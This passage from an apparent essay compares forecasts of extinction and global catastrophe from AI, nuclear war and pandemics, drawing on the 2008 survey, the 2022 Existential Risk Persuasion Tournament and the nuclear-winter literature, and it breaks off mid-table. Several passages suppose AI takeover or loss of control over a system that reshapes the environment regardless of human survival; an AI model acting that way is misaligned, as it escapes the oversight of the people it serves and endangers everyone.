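Sandberg and Bostrom called the survey informal and said readers should treat the results cautiously. They left out blank answers, although some people may have left a blank to mean zero. They also warned of unpacking bias, the tendency to give a danger more weight when it is split into specific parts. The median estimate for extinction by molecular nanotechnology weapons (hypothetical weapons built atom by atom) was 5%, higher than the 4% median for extinction by all wars. Either people expected much of the killing to happen outside war, or they were not thinking very carefully about how the questions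 overlapped.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies methods of prediction, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Of the 169 participants, 89 were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record in earlier forecasting competitions, and 80 were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology or existential risk in general. They wrote down their forecasts and reasons, debated them in teams, and revised their forecasts. The organizers paid for good arguments and for accuracy.

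Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to reward the forecaster for accuracy, so for long-range questions the institute rewarded participants for predicting what the other participants would say, a method called reciprocal scoring. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, cautions that there is little evidence on whether people who do well at this are also accurate about the distant future.

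Williams sets out the tournament's two levels of severity in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* A catastrophe is the death of at least 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period. Extinction is a fall in the world's population to below 5,000. The table gives the median estimates of the chance of each by 2100. The expert columns use estimates from specialists in each hazard, except in the last row, which uses those from experts in all the fields.

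| Hazard | Superforecasters: catastrophe | Superforecasters: extinction | Experts: catastrophe | Experts: extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | 8% | 0.55% |
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 12% | 3% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 3% | 1% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.85% | 0.01% |
| All causes | 9% | 1% | 20% | 6% |

Superforecasters ranked the top two hazards differently depending on the outcome. They thought nuclear weapons almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but AI about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to reduce it to under 5,000 people. Their estimate for nuclear weapons falls by a factor of 54 from the first outcome to the second, and their estimate for AI falls by a factor of about six. The experts thought AI more likely than nuclear weapons to cause either outcome, by a factor of one and a half for the first and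 more than five for the second.

AI experts put the probability of extinction from AI at a quarter of their figure for catastrophe, and superforecasters put it at less than a fifth, whereas the 2008 medians suggest that the risk is all or nothing. The threshold for catastrophe was slightly lower than the billion deaths in the 2008 question, but that probably explains little of the difference. The 2008 respondents were different people, so the difference doesn't show that anyone changed their mind.

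Superforecasters and nuclear experts differed by a factor of two in their estimates of the probability of nuclear catastrophe, and by a factor of seven for nuclear extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that they may have disagreed more about how bad a nuclear winter would be than about the chance of a nuclear war. Forecasters who thought extinction unlikely argued that a war between great powers would mostly hit the Northern Hemisphere, and that nobody would target remote islands or the Arctic tundra. Some participants similarly argued that an AI would have little reason to spend resources hunting down people in remote places.

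The pathogen figures are weaker than the others. The institute asked about pathogens only in separate surveys, with no debate or written reasons, because its funders worried that a discussion might give people dangerous ideas. Only seven biorisk experts answered the last survey, so their 1% estimate for extinction by engineered pathogens means little by itself. It would put engineered pathogens above nuclear weapons, whereas Williams reports that the experts as a single group ranked biorisk below both nuclear weapons and AI.

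A second survey after the tournament asked for forecasts on the assumption that artificial general intelligence, here meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, would arrive by 2070. The median superforecaster who answered put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1%, up from 0.225% without the assumption. For AI experts, the median rose from 2% to 6%. The corresponding figure in Ord's AI estimate was 20%. His figure counts any loss of control, not only extinction, so it could be higher than the superforecasters' even if he and they agreed about what AI would do, but a twentyfold gap is hard to explain by definitions alone.

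### How far to trust the small numbers

The probability of extinction is very hard to elicit, even if extinction is a definite event. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains". When the institute surveyed the public, people who answered in odds (one in so many) gave extinction estimates about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. In a discussion below the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one of its employees guessed that the wording mattered less to experts, who mostly had settled views, and to superforecasters, who are used to probabilities, but nobody had tested this. An extinction-only budget consists entirely of small probabilities,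 so this problem affects it more than it affects a budget that also covers more common disasters.

The choice of experts probably matters too. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters said they had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement in which existential risk is a central concern. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

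The participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the AI figures reflect what they thought before that. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side persuaded the other much in four months of argument. They also found that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run.

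Later work hasn't settled whether to believe the experts or the superforecasters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the two groups did about equally well overall on 38 short-term questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. That removes one reason to prefer the superforecasters' lower figures, but it is weak evidence about the groups' extinction forecasts, since predicting an AI benchmark score is a very different task.

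In another follow-up, the institute brought together 22 people who were either very worried or very sceptical about AI. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the worried group put the risk by 2100 at 25% and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports much closer medians, 40% and 30%, when the two groups were asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of outcomes, including a fall of at least half in the human population together with a large drop in wellbeing. Karger took this to mean that the groups mostly disagreed about timing. But the institute changed both the period and the list of outcomes, so some of the agreement may come from counting disasters that people survive.

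### What could kill everyone

In his review, ÓhÉigeartaigh considers only the question "what could kill everyone, and how likely is it to happen?" and sets aside irrecoverable collapse and dystopia. The research organization RAND has since published a study of AI that examines extinction in the same narrow sense.

He found the evidence strongest for natural hazards. By one estimate, based on how long the genus *Homo* has survived, the chance of extinction from natural causes is below 1 in 870,000 a year, or about 1 in 8,700 a century. He also cites another researcher's caution that this record can't show how natural shocks would interact with the weaknesses of modern civilization.

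*Extinction of the human species* concludes that nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly. The most credible route to a global catastrophe is a nuclear winter, and climate modellers disagree about how severe it would be. ÓhÉigeartaigh was more worried that a world struggling after such a war would be unable to deal with other threats, such as an approaching asteroid.

He considered it very unlikely that a natural pandemic would be the main cause of human extinction, and knew of no credible work describing a plausible way for it to happen. The disease would have to reach nearly everyone on Earth and kill or sterilize almost all of them, whereas the influenza of 1918 killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population. A pandemic could more plausibly contribute to extinction alongside other disasters. Infectious disease played a part in 3.7% of the known species extinctions between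 1500 and 2008.

Engineered disease is harder to assess. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites researchers who called the chance of extinction from a biological weapon "extremely low" and compares this with Ord's estimate of 1 in 30, without claiming that either is right. He thinks that here too the most plausible route to extinction involves several pathogens, or disease combined with other disasters.

For AI, he links extinction most directly to losing control of a system with superhuman planning ability, which might reshape the environment regardless of whether people survive. But his evidence for the probability of this isn't limited to extinction. He cites a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in which between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction "or an equivalently bad outcome", and he describes Ord's 1 in 10 estimate for existential catastrophe as a likelihood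 of extinction.

He concludes that killing every human being is "a very high bar", even for several disasters together. He still thinks that the likelihood and scale of nuclear war and pandemics strongly justify work to prevent them. One of his reasons is that a civilization that avoids them will have more resources and better institutions when it faces something that could kill everyone. Someone who accepts this can't rank hazards by direct extinction risk alone, because a war that everyone expects humanity to survive may still make a later extinction more likely.

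### Outcomes that score zero

The main objection to counting only extinction is that it leaves out permanent dystopia and permanent collapse. A world government that tortured its subjects for a million years would add nothing to the estimated risk as long as some of them survived. Several respondents to Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 survey seem to have noticed this omission. When invited to add risks, they suggested totalitarian world government, which the survey's questions about numbers killed could not cover.

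Counting only extinction could also change the AI row a great deal. If half of the takeovers in Ord's estimate left people alive, his 1 in 10 would become 1 in 20, even though the estimated chance of a takeover would stay the same. The reduction might be larger, since he allows that AI systems might keep people around. Ord puts the risk from AI at a hundred times the risk from nuclear war, and the superforecasters put it at five times, so Hadshar's claim that they agree about the ratios between hazards is only loosely true. Part of the difference could come from takeovers with survivors, which Ord counts and the superforecasters don't.

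Narrowing the definition of a catastrophe doesn't always shift the comparison between hazards in the same direction. Counting only the death of everyone, instead of the death of a tenth of humanity, raises the estimated risk from AI relative to nuclear war, because forecasters expect more people to survive a war. Counting only extinction, instead of everything in Ord's definition of existential catastrophe, may lower AI's relative risk, if much of the AI risk is permanent disempowerment.

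Extinction-only budgets also have a problem with which dates to include. If the survivors of a nuclear war never rebuilt and died out twenty thousand years later, a budget limited to extinctions by 2100 would leave the war out. A budget with no time limit would include it, but then somebody would have to estimate how likely the survivors were to recover, and the extinction-only rule was supposed to make that forecast unnecessary.

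The obvious reply is that a risk budget could have separate columns for extinction, unrecoverable collapse and lasting dystopia. Suppose hazard A has a 0.1% chance of killing everyone and a 0.1% chance of causing an unrecoverable collapse, while hazard B has a 0.02% chance of killing everyone and a 2% chance of leading to a lasting dystopia. If only extinction counts, A is five times as bad as B. If all the permanent outcomes count equally, B is about ten times as bad as A. Readers could see both results, and those who distrust forecasts of recovery or judgments about dystopia could still use the extinction figures.

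This seems right to me as bookkeeping, but it answers the objection only if someone fills in the other columns.

The 2008 survey and the 2022 tournament separated outcomes by number of deaths, so neither produced a figure for futures in which people live on without civilization or without freedom. Separate figures also help only if readers keep them apart. Hadshar's table puts Ord's figures for existential catastrophe beside the tournament's forecasts of extinction, and the warning that Ord's definition is broader appears only in a footnote.

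## The view that collapse should count even if civilization recovers

Suppose a nuclear war kills four billion people and destroys civilization everywhere, and the survivors' descendants rebuild it after three centuries. Ord would leave this war out of his table because humanity regains its long-term potential. A budget that counts only extinction would also leave it out because people survive. Some researchers, grant-makers and governments think any list of the world's worst risks should include it.

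Some people who hold this view would count a war that caused a collapse because of its deaths, whatever happened afterwards. Others would count it because nobody could be sure in advance that the survivors would rebuild. People who care only about permanent loss can accept the second reason, so it departs less from Ord's view.

### Deaths among people alive now

Four billion deaths would be just as catastrophic for the people who died and those who lost them if civilization later recovered. But Ord's estimate of existential risk from nuclear war counts such a disaster only if humanity also loses its potential.

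The field's vocabulary can make deaths in a recoverable collapse sound minor. Beckstead (2015), in *The Long-Term Significance of Reducing Global Catastrophic Risks*, quotes Luke Muehlhauser, a former director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contrasting a full existential catastrophe with a "merely billions dead" one. Muehlhauser was explaining why AI might be the most urgent risk, and he used "merely" to compare those deaths with the loss of the whole future.

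Some philosophers don't accept that comparison. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns argues that extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and trauma it could cause, not because it would prevent people from being born.

### One picture of a desirable future

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) object that Bostrom's definition of existential risk, Ord's, and the one based on expected value all depend in practice on one group's idea of a good future. They call this the techno-utopian approach, which combines transhumanism with total utilitarianism (the view that the best outcome has the greatest total wellbeing) and strong longtermism (the view that effects on the far future should often decide what people do now). They doubt that many people hold all three beliefs. In one survey of philosophers, fewer than a quarter identified with consequentialism, the broader family of theories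 that includes utilitarianism.

Cremer and Kemp's best example is Bostrom's category of plateauing. If people lived sustainably and equitably for the next billion years without major new technology, Bostrom would class that as an existential catastrophe, along with extinction in a nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp think few people would see the two as morally equivalent. Bostrom can put both in one category without holding that they are equally bad. But a risk budget that assigns each hazard a single probability of existential catastrophe gives both outcomes the same weight.

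Ord tries to stay neutral about what humanity's potential is. He proposes that people first make the world safe and then take their time deciding what they want from the future, a stage he calls the Long Reflection. Cremer and Kemp answer that nobody can identify the threats to humanity's potential without first deciding what that potential is. They also object that Ord counts a permanent return to life without farming as an existential catastrophe but doesn't explain why farming would bring people closer to their potential. Someone who cares mostly about freedom or equality might not think that future so bad.

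Cremer and Kemp suggest that researchers study the probability of global catastrophes and of extinction separately from the ethics of the long-run future. This would give recoverable collapse a place of its own, but their objection alone doesn't show that it deserves one. Someone could fully accept the objection and still count only extinction, and Cremer and Kemp agree that different moral views come closest to consensus there. Counting catastrophes also depends on values. Beckstead mentions people who suspect that modern civilization does more harm than good, and apart from the deaths, they might not regard its collapse as a loss.

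### Whether anyone can recognize a permanent collapse

Two nuclear wars could each leave 80 million survivors and no working government, yet people might rebuild within five hundred years after one and never rebuild after the other. An observer in the year after either war couldn't tell whether people would recover. Cremer and Kemp call the distinction between existential and other global catastrophes "hazy and arbitrary" for this reason. Economists struggle to forecast GDP a year ahead, so forecasts of what will happen over thousands of years after a collapse deserve very little trust.

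Beckstead, writing for the Open Philanthropy Project, compares humanity to a sapling in the care of someone who knows almost nothing about trees. Even if the sapling survived having 40% of its branches cut off, this person couldn't be confident that the full-grown tree would be unaffected. History provides little evidence, because by his figures the 1918 influenza and the two world wars each killed 5% of the world's population or less. The Black Death killed between 17% and 45%, but it came before the rapid progress of recent centuries, so it couldn't have interrupted that progress.

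Beckstead thinks recovery is much more likely than not. His argument needs only a small chance that civilization fails to recover, because disasters that kill hundreds of millions are so much more likely than extinction. By the superforecasters' estimates in the 2022 tournament, nuclear catastrophes that kill at least a tenth of humanity but leave survivors are about 53 times as likely as nuclear extinction. If only 2% of them led to a permanent loss of potential, they would add as much existential risk as nuclear extinction does. For AI, the same forecasters' estimates put that share at about 22%. This fits Beckstead's exception for AI, where he thinks extinction may be about as likely as a lesser catastrophe.

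Even 2% may be too high for many of these nuclear wars, since killing a tenth of humanity might not cause civilization to collapse. The calculation also gives no reason to count a collapse that people are certain to recover from. It does give a reason not to round the chance of permanent loss down to zero, but Ord's method already avoids this by giving unrecoverable collapse some weight.

### The cost of a delay

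A collapse might have permanent effects even if civilization recovers completely. In *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) describe four paths that civilization could take over the rest of its existence: staying much as it is, suffering a catastrophe, changing radically through new technology, or spreading into space. They think civilization is unlikely to stay as it is for long, so a collapse would probably delay one of the larger changes.

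The loss from the delay depends on how civilization grows afterwards. Suppose its size would have been 2^t, with t measured in doubling times. If a collapse sets it back by n doubling times, its size is 2^(t−n), which is smaller by a factor of 2^n at every later date. The loss is permanent if growth continues forever, or if it stops on a fixed date because the expansion of the universe has put the remaining galaxies out of reach. If growth stops at a fixed size, such as a fully settled galaxy, the delayed civilization gets there later but ends up just as large.

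Baum and colleagues also give a reason to think growth in space would be much slower than exponential. A civilization spreading from the Earth at a maximum speed fills a sphere, so its volume grows at most with the cube of time. If it spread this way for a billion years, a collapse that delayed it by ten thousand years would reduce its final size by about 0.003%. Delay is therefore a strong reason to count recoverable collapse only if growth stays close to exponential until some deadline.

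Baum and colleagues conclude that extinction risks "may not be categorically more important" than large disasters that people survive. They base this on the value lost through delay and on doubts about recovery, especially the recovery of industry. They assume total utilitarianism, though only as an illustration, and some of them reject it. Someone could therefore agree with them without giving special weight to the people alive today.

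### Severity and likelihood in law and grant-making

Governments usually plan for disasters by asking how bad and how likely they would be. In 2022, the U.S. Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act. According to *Senate Report 117-254*, the bill was meant to have a committee of federal agencies determine which risks could "significantly harm, set back, or destroy human civilization" worldwide, and how likely each was.

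In a RAND assessment for the US government, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) distinguish global catastrophic risks, which involve events that could significantly harm or set back civilization on a global scale, from existential risks, which involve human extinction. A worldwide collapse is therefore a catastrophic risk whether or not civilization recovers. Their definition of "existential" is narrower than Ord's, which also covers unrecoverable collapse.

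These definitions don't include a number of deaths, but others do. Baum's (2009) review of *Global Catastrophic Risks* reports that the book's editors, Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, set the threshold at roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage. Cremer and Kemp cite a loss of 10% of humanity as a typical threshold, which would now be about 800 million deaths. The Black Death meets both thresholds, while the 1918 influenza and both world wars meet only the lower one.

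Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, has one of the widest definitions of global catastrophic risk. Its *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2014) uses the term for risks that could make humanity's very long-term trajectory less favourable. The examples range from a dramatic slowdown in the improvement of living standards to the end of industrial civilization and human extinction. This definition covers much milder events than Ord's, but it still excludes a disaster whose effects ended within a century. The paper adds that risks too small to hold back human flourishing for centuries might still deserve a donor's money, because governments and companies have too little incentive to prevent unlikely disasters that would harm everyone.

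The wording has since become looser, and harm no longer has to be permanent to qualify. Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities* defines these risks by "severe or even irreversible harm" on a global scale and gives the example of a pandemic that collapses the world economy. In Open Philanthropy's *Our Global Health and Wellbeing and Global Catastrophic Risks Grantmaking Portfolios*, the staff say they tend to judge grants against these risks by how much they reduce the chance of an event that "endangers billions of people". Despite the wider definition, Coefficient Giving says it focuses mainly on advanced AI and bioengineering.

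Beckstead gives two practical reasons for working on catastrophes that people would survive. Such catastrophes are more likely than extinction, so it may be easier to win broad support for preventing them and to work out how society should respond.

### What happens to the ranking

The estimated probabilities for nuclear war and pandemics are closer to the probability for AI when forecasts cover large death tolls instead of extinction, and some forecasters give nuclear war a higher probability than AI. The table divides the estimated probability for AI by the probability for each other hazard. The last row uses Metaculus forecasts as of September 2023, which appear in *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* (2023).

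| Forecasters | AI ÷ nuclear war, extinction | AI ÷ nuclear war, catastrophe | AI ÷ engineered disease, extinction | AI ÷ engineered disease, catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference survey, 2008 | 5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 5 | 0.5 | 38 | 2.7 |
| Specialists in each hazard, 2022 | 5.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 4 |
| Metaculus, 2023 | 57 | 2.2 | 48 | 4 |

"Catastrophe" means a billion deaths in the 2008 survey and the death of a tenth of humanity in the other rows. The Metaculus extinction figures are for the death of at least 95% of humanity. Nuclear war moves up in every row. Engineered disease moves up in every row except the specialists', where the extinction figure comes from only seven biorisk experts.

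The death of a tenth of humanity and the death of everyone still count as one event each in these ratios. Someone who cares about the people alive now would want to compare expected deaths. If there are eight billion people and every catastrophe short of extinction kills exactly a tenth of them, the superforecasters' medians imply roughly 44 million expected deaths from AI by 2100, 37 million from nuclear weapons, 8 million from natural pathogens and 7 million from engineered ones. AI is then about 1.2 times as great a risk as nuclear weapons and 5.5 times as great as natural disease, compared with five times and about 200 times when only extinction counts. Nuclear weapons would cause the most expected deaths if the average nuclear catastrophe killed 13% of humanity and the average AI catastrophe still killed 10%.

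### Replies from those who count permanent loss

One reply is that this approach lumps together outcomes of very different sizes. In the median estimates from Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 survey, superintelligent AI and the worst natural pandemic were equally likely to kill a billion people, so a list of billion-death events would rank them equally, but AI was a hundred times as likely to kill everyone. On Bostrom's figure of 10^16 future lives, extinction would lose ten million times as many lives as a disaster that killed a billion people and then ended.

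That gap is much smaller if existential risk stays high, and the philosopher David Thorstad works out by how much in *High risk, low reward*, starting from a simple model by Ord. Each century of human life has the value v, and in every century there is the same risk r of extinction. The expected value of the future is then

v × (1 − r) / r

With r at 20%, the future is worth only four centuries like this one. With r at 0.1%, it is worth almost a thousand.

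If r stayed at Ord's 1 in 6, the future would be worth 5v, and his 0.1% chance of a nuclear existential catastrophe would carry an expected loss of 0.005v. His estimates also imply a 4.9% chance of a full-scale nuclear war that doesn't destroy humanity's potential. If such a war destroyed a tenth of one century's value, it would add an expected loss of 0.0049v, almost as much as the expected loss from existential catastrophe.

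Ord doesn't expect the risk to stay that high. Thorstad doubts there is good evidence that it will fall sharply after a few dangerous centuries, an idea he calls the time of perils hypothesis. If the risk per century were 1 in 6 for two centuries and 0.1% after that, the future would be worth about 700v. The permanent losses from nuclear war would then outweigh the temporary ones by about 140 to 1.

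The other reply is that people can care about billions of deaths without redefining existential risk. A government could list expected deaths this century beside the chance of permanent loss, and Ord's estimate for nuclear war would stay at 1 in 1,000. This answers the complaint that his table leaves out the dead, but a funder with one grant to give would still have to decide which figure matters more. Beckstead separates the aim of minimizing expected deaths from the aim of protecting humanity's long-term potential, and which hazards take priority can depend on the aim.

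Cremer and Kemp care most about which hazards get priority. They think that sorting hazards into existential and merely catastrophic leads researchers to neglect the second group and favour speculative dangers, such as AI, for which they can describe in full how everyone would die. They would instead ask how much each event raises the overall chance of extinction, including through its effects on other hazards. Nuclear war and pandemics might well rank higher under that test, and someone who counts only permanent loss could accept the result. But the test would require forecasts of how the world would develop after a catastrophe, which Cremer and Kemp themselves say nobody can make with much confidence.

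## Whether nuclear war or a pandemic would leave survivors

Estimates of what follows a catastrophe depend first on a forecast of who would still be alive a few years later. In the formula for a hazard's row, this forecast determines how much probability goes to x, the chance that everyone dies, and how much to c, the chance that civilization ends but some people live. Most recent writers put x close to zero for nuclear war and natural disease, but they disagree sharply about engineered disease.

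### From burning cities to famine

The explosions in a large nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people, and the cold that followed could kill billions. A nuclear weapon starts fires across a wide area of a city. If there is enough to burn, the fires may merge into a firestorm, and its column of hot air can carry soot many kilometres up.

Rain washes soot out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but no rain falls in the stratosphere, the layer above the clouds, so soot that gets there stays for years. According to *Public health and nuclear winter*, this soot spreads around the globe and blocks sunlight, which cools the surface. Rainfall also declines, and crops fail. Strictly, a nuclear winter is cooling so severe that summers become as cold as normal winters, but many researchers also use the term for milder cooling.

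Hunger would then depend partly on trade policy, because countries short of food would probably stop exporting it. People in countries that rely on imports could starve even if harvests there held up fairly well.

Researchers measure the soot in teragrams (Tg), or millions of tonnes. The best-known estimates of the famine come from Lili Xia and colleagues, who in 2022 combined models of the climate, crops and fisheries to study wars that put between 5 and 150 Tg of soot into the stratosphere. They estimated that a war between India and Pakistan could kill more than 2 billion people, and a war between the United States and Russia more than 5 billion, as ÓhÉigeartaigh reports in *Extinction of the human species*.

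In the smallest war modelled, India and Pakistan use a hundred weapons about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The attacks kill 27 million people, and 255 million have no food at the end of the second year. In the largest war, 4,400 weapons, each more powerful than those in the smallest war, kill 360 million people directly, and the air over the world's farmland cools by almost 15 °C. At the end of the second year, 5.3 billion people have no food. A year or two later, harvests of the main crops are about 90% below normal.

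For these figures, Xia and colleagues assumed that countries stop trading food and that people eat all the stored food in the first year. They left out some factors that would worsen the famine, such as fuel and fertilizer shortages, and some that would ease it, such as greenhouses and hardier crops. Their model covers 6.7 billion people, the 2010 population of the countries they studied. Subtracting the 5.3 billion without food and the 360 million killed directly leaves about a billion people alive after the worst war they modelled.

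### How much soot would reach the stratosphere

Reisner and colleagues (2018) at Los Alamos National Laboratory doubt that a nuclear war between India and Pakistan would cause a nuclear winter. In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, they found only limited and short-lived cooling, mostly around the Arctic. They pointed out that large forest fires and volcanic eruptions have had little long-term effect on the climate.

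Reisner's team simulated a war of the same size as the one studied by researchers at Rutgers University, the University of Colorado and the National Center for Atmospheric Research, so the size of the war doesn't explain its different result. *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*, a later study with a third set of models, gives the standard case as a hundred 15-kiloton weapons. According to *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020), the two groups disagree about how much soot there would be and what kind of fire would follow an explosion over a crowded city. Members of the other group replied that Reisner's team had simulated a suburb instead of a dense city, had stopped the simulated fire after 40 minutes, and had left out the heat that water vapour releases when it condenses, which would lift the smoke higher.

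Both groups cite forest fires as evidence. Xia and colleagues noted that smoke from fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019–20 absorbed sunlight, rose high into the stratosphere and stayed there for months, as their models predict for smoke from a nuclear war. But those fires lofted at most 0.02 Tg of soot, 1/250 of the amount in the smallest war in the 2022 study. They are good evidence that smoke can rise this way, but not of how much soot a burning city would produce. The firestorms of the Second World War don't resolve that question either, because there were too few for any cooling to stand out from ordinary variations in the weather.

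The amount of soot could change the death toll by billions. *Islands, nuclear winter, and trade disruption as a human existential risk factor*, by Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson, mentions a middle estimate of about 30 Tg of soot for a war between the United States and Russia, with a 90% range from 14 to 66 Tg. In Xia's results, wars that produce 27 or 37 Tg leave between 1.4 and 2.1 billion people without food, well under half the number for 150 Tg.

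The U.S. Congress asked the National Academies, which advise the government on science, to review the environmental effects of nuclear war. Their report, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*, came out in June 2025. The committee did no modelling of its own, and radioactive fallout was outside its remit. According to the Arms Control Association's *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, the report's main aims were to find gaps in existing research and give scientists a basis for coordinating new work.

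The committee followed the chain from the choice of targets to the effects on society and found two links especially uncertain: the fires and what they emit, and how people, governments and economies would respond. Errors at each link carry over to the next, so uncertainty grows along the chain. Scientists know little about how much fuel modern cities contain, how rubble burns, or whether firefighters could help. The committee recommended that several teams run the same scenarios through different models and compare the results, as climate scientists already do for global warming.

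The committee also criticized earlier studies for assuming wars that were too large. Many assumed that the two sides would fire tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, more than now exist, and some assumed that a country would use its whole arsenal, when about half is more likely. The committee proposed four scenarios for future work, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads. The largest has fewer than half as many weapons as the war in which Xia and colleagues estimated more than 5 billion deaths. When the report came out, the committee advised focusing less on extreme cases and more on the "realm of possible outcomes", according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*.

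This is not a finding that nuclear winter would be mild. The committee warned that the oceans might stay cold for decades after the smoke cleared, and that spreading ice might reflect enough sunlight to prolong the cold. It also found that few models can simulate how living things respond to sudden cooling, because scientists have mostly studied gradual warming. Researchers still use the same extremes. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) uses simulations of 5 Tg and 150 Tg.

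The argument about soot matters little to someone who counts only extinction, but far more to someone who counts deaths or thinks a collapse might be permanent. If Reisner and colleagues are right, most people outside the warring countries would live through a regional war. If Xia and colleagues are right about the largest war, a billion people would still be alive two years later.

### Why later writers expect survivors

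In the 1950s, the common fear was radiation. Nevil Shute's novel *On the Beach* (1957) ends with the last people on Earth dying in Melbourne as fallout drifts south from a war in the Northern Hemisphere. In the early 1980s, several prominent writers still thought extinction possible. Jonathan Schell argued in his bestseller *The Fate of the Earth* (1982) that a nuclear war might kill everyone and that nobody had the right to take that risk. The astronomer Carl Sagan, one of the scientists who proposed nuclear winter in 1983, thought it could cause extinction. The biologist Paul Ehrlich and colleagues including Sagan wrote in *Science* the same year that they could not exclude the extinction of *Homo sapiens*.

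Green (2024), in *Nuclear War Impacts on Distant, Non-Combatant Countries*, notes that Brian Martin disputed Schell's argument on several grounds at the time. Green, who worked in the 1980s on a government-funded study of New Zealand's prospects after a nuclear war, calls it a fallacy that such a war would doom everyone. He thinks this belief did practical harm, because countries far from the fighting had no reason to plan for a disaster they didn't expect to survive.

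The argument that fallout could cause extinction was the first to fail. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that fallout from every weapon at the height of the Cold War couldn't really have threatened humanity with extinction. Green's figures show why distance protects people. Between 30% and 50% of the radioactive material from ground-level explosions comes down within two days, mostly close to the blast. About 35% stays in the lower atmosphere and falls within weeks, in the same hemisphere. Only about 13% rises high enough to circle the globe, and it decays for months or years before it lands. Green estimates that 2% of that 13% would reach New Zealand, or roughly 0.3% of all the fallout. Scientists who advised the 1980s study expected the extra cancers over 70 years to be too few to detect.

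Arsenals also shrank. *Extinction of the human species* puts the peak at more than 70,000 warheads in the 1980s and the total in 2023 at about 12,500, nearly all of them American or Russian. This should make extinction less likely, but it explains less of the change in opinion than it seems to. Green reports that early estimates of deaths from nuclear winter ran from one to four billion, when about 4.7 billion people were alive, so the upper figure was about 85% of humanity. The 5.3 billion people without food in the largest war Xia models are about 80% of that model's population. The worst estimates of the toll have therefore hardly changed as a share of humanity, but most researchers now expect the remaining fifth to survive.

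Ord says the views of nuclear winter researchers persuaded him more than any particular piece of science. They don't suggest that nuclear winter could cause extinction, and when asked they say they don't see how it could, although people who spend their careers on it might be expected to hold the most alarming views. Luke Oman, who has modelled the climate after a nuclear war, put the chance of extinction after a full-scale war between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. He reasoned that the Southern Hemisphere would suffer less than the North and that humanity's ancestors had survived the eruption of the Toba supervolcano about 74,000 years ago.

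Climate modellers can testify about cold and crops, but they have no special knowledge of how armies or starving crowds would behave. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that scientists once thought the Toba eruption had nearly wiped out humanity and that more recent evidence suggests otherwise. This helps Oman's argument, but Toba is an imperfect comparison because its survivors were foragers who already knew how to live without farms, shops or fuel.

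Ord's estimate of a 2% chance that a full-scale war would end humanity's potential is 200 to 2,000 times Oman's estimate of the chance of extinction. If both are right, nearly all of Ord's 2% must come from a collapse without recovery, or from something that the climate models don't contain. Ord says he is mainly concerned about "residual" risks. Nuclear weapons had existed for 38 years before anyone suggested nuclear winter, so there may be other effects that nobody has thought of. A future arms race could also produce ten or a hundred times as many weapons, since a country that feared losing 99% of its weapons in a first strike might want a hundred times as many. Fallout could then become an extinction risk.

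He thinks uncertainty should usually raise the estimate of extinction risk in cases like this. Scientists could rule out extinction from a nuclear winter if they knew the most people it could kill, but they are unsure of that number.

### New Zealand and south-east Australia

Ord also thinks a worldwide collapse is unlikely. His definition requires civilization to disappear everywhere, so one region that kept going would prevent it. In *The Precipice*, he suggests that New Zealand and the south-east of Australia might survive, because they are unlikely to be direct targets and their coastal location would spare them the worst of the cold. He finds it hard to see why they wouldn't survive with "most of their technology (and institutions) intact". He told Wiblin and colleagues that people there could fish and, though they would have to do without new microprocessors from China, could probably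 continue as an industrial society.

The evidence on food supports him. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* cites estimates that a severe nuclear winter could cool New Zealand by up to 5 °C and cut its crop yields by 8% to 61%. A fall of 3 °C would delay the wheat harvest in Canterbury by about 40 days, and grain might not ripen at all in the far south. These losses are large, but New Zealand exports most of the food it produces.

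Boyd and Wilson checked 38 island countries by combining each one's normal food production with the reductions in Xia's models. They looked for islands that could still produce 2,200 kilocalories per person per day, roughly enough for people to keep their weight. After 150 Tg of soot, only five could. The table shows these five and two that could not, with production in kilocalories per person per day.

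| Country | Normal production | After 5 Tg | After 150 Tg | Extra people it could feed after 150 Tg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 12,938 | 12,989 | 9,483 | 85 million |
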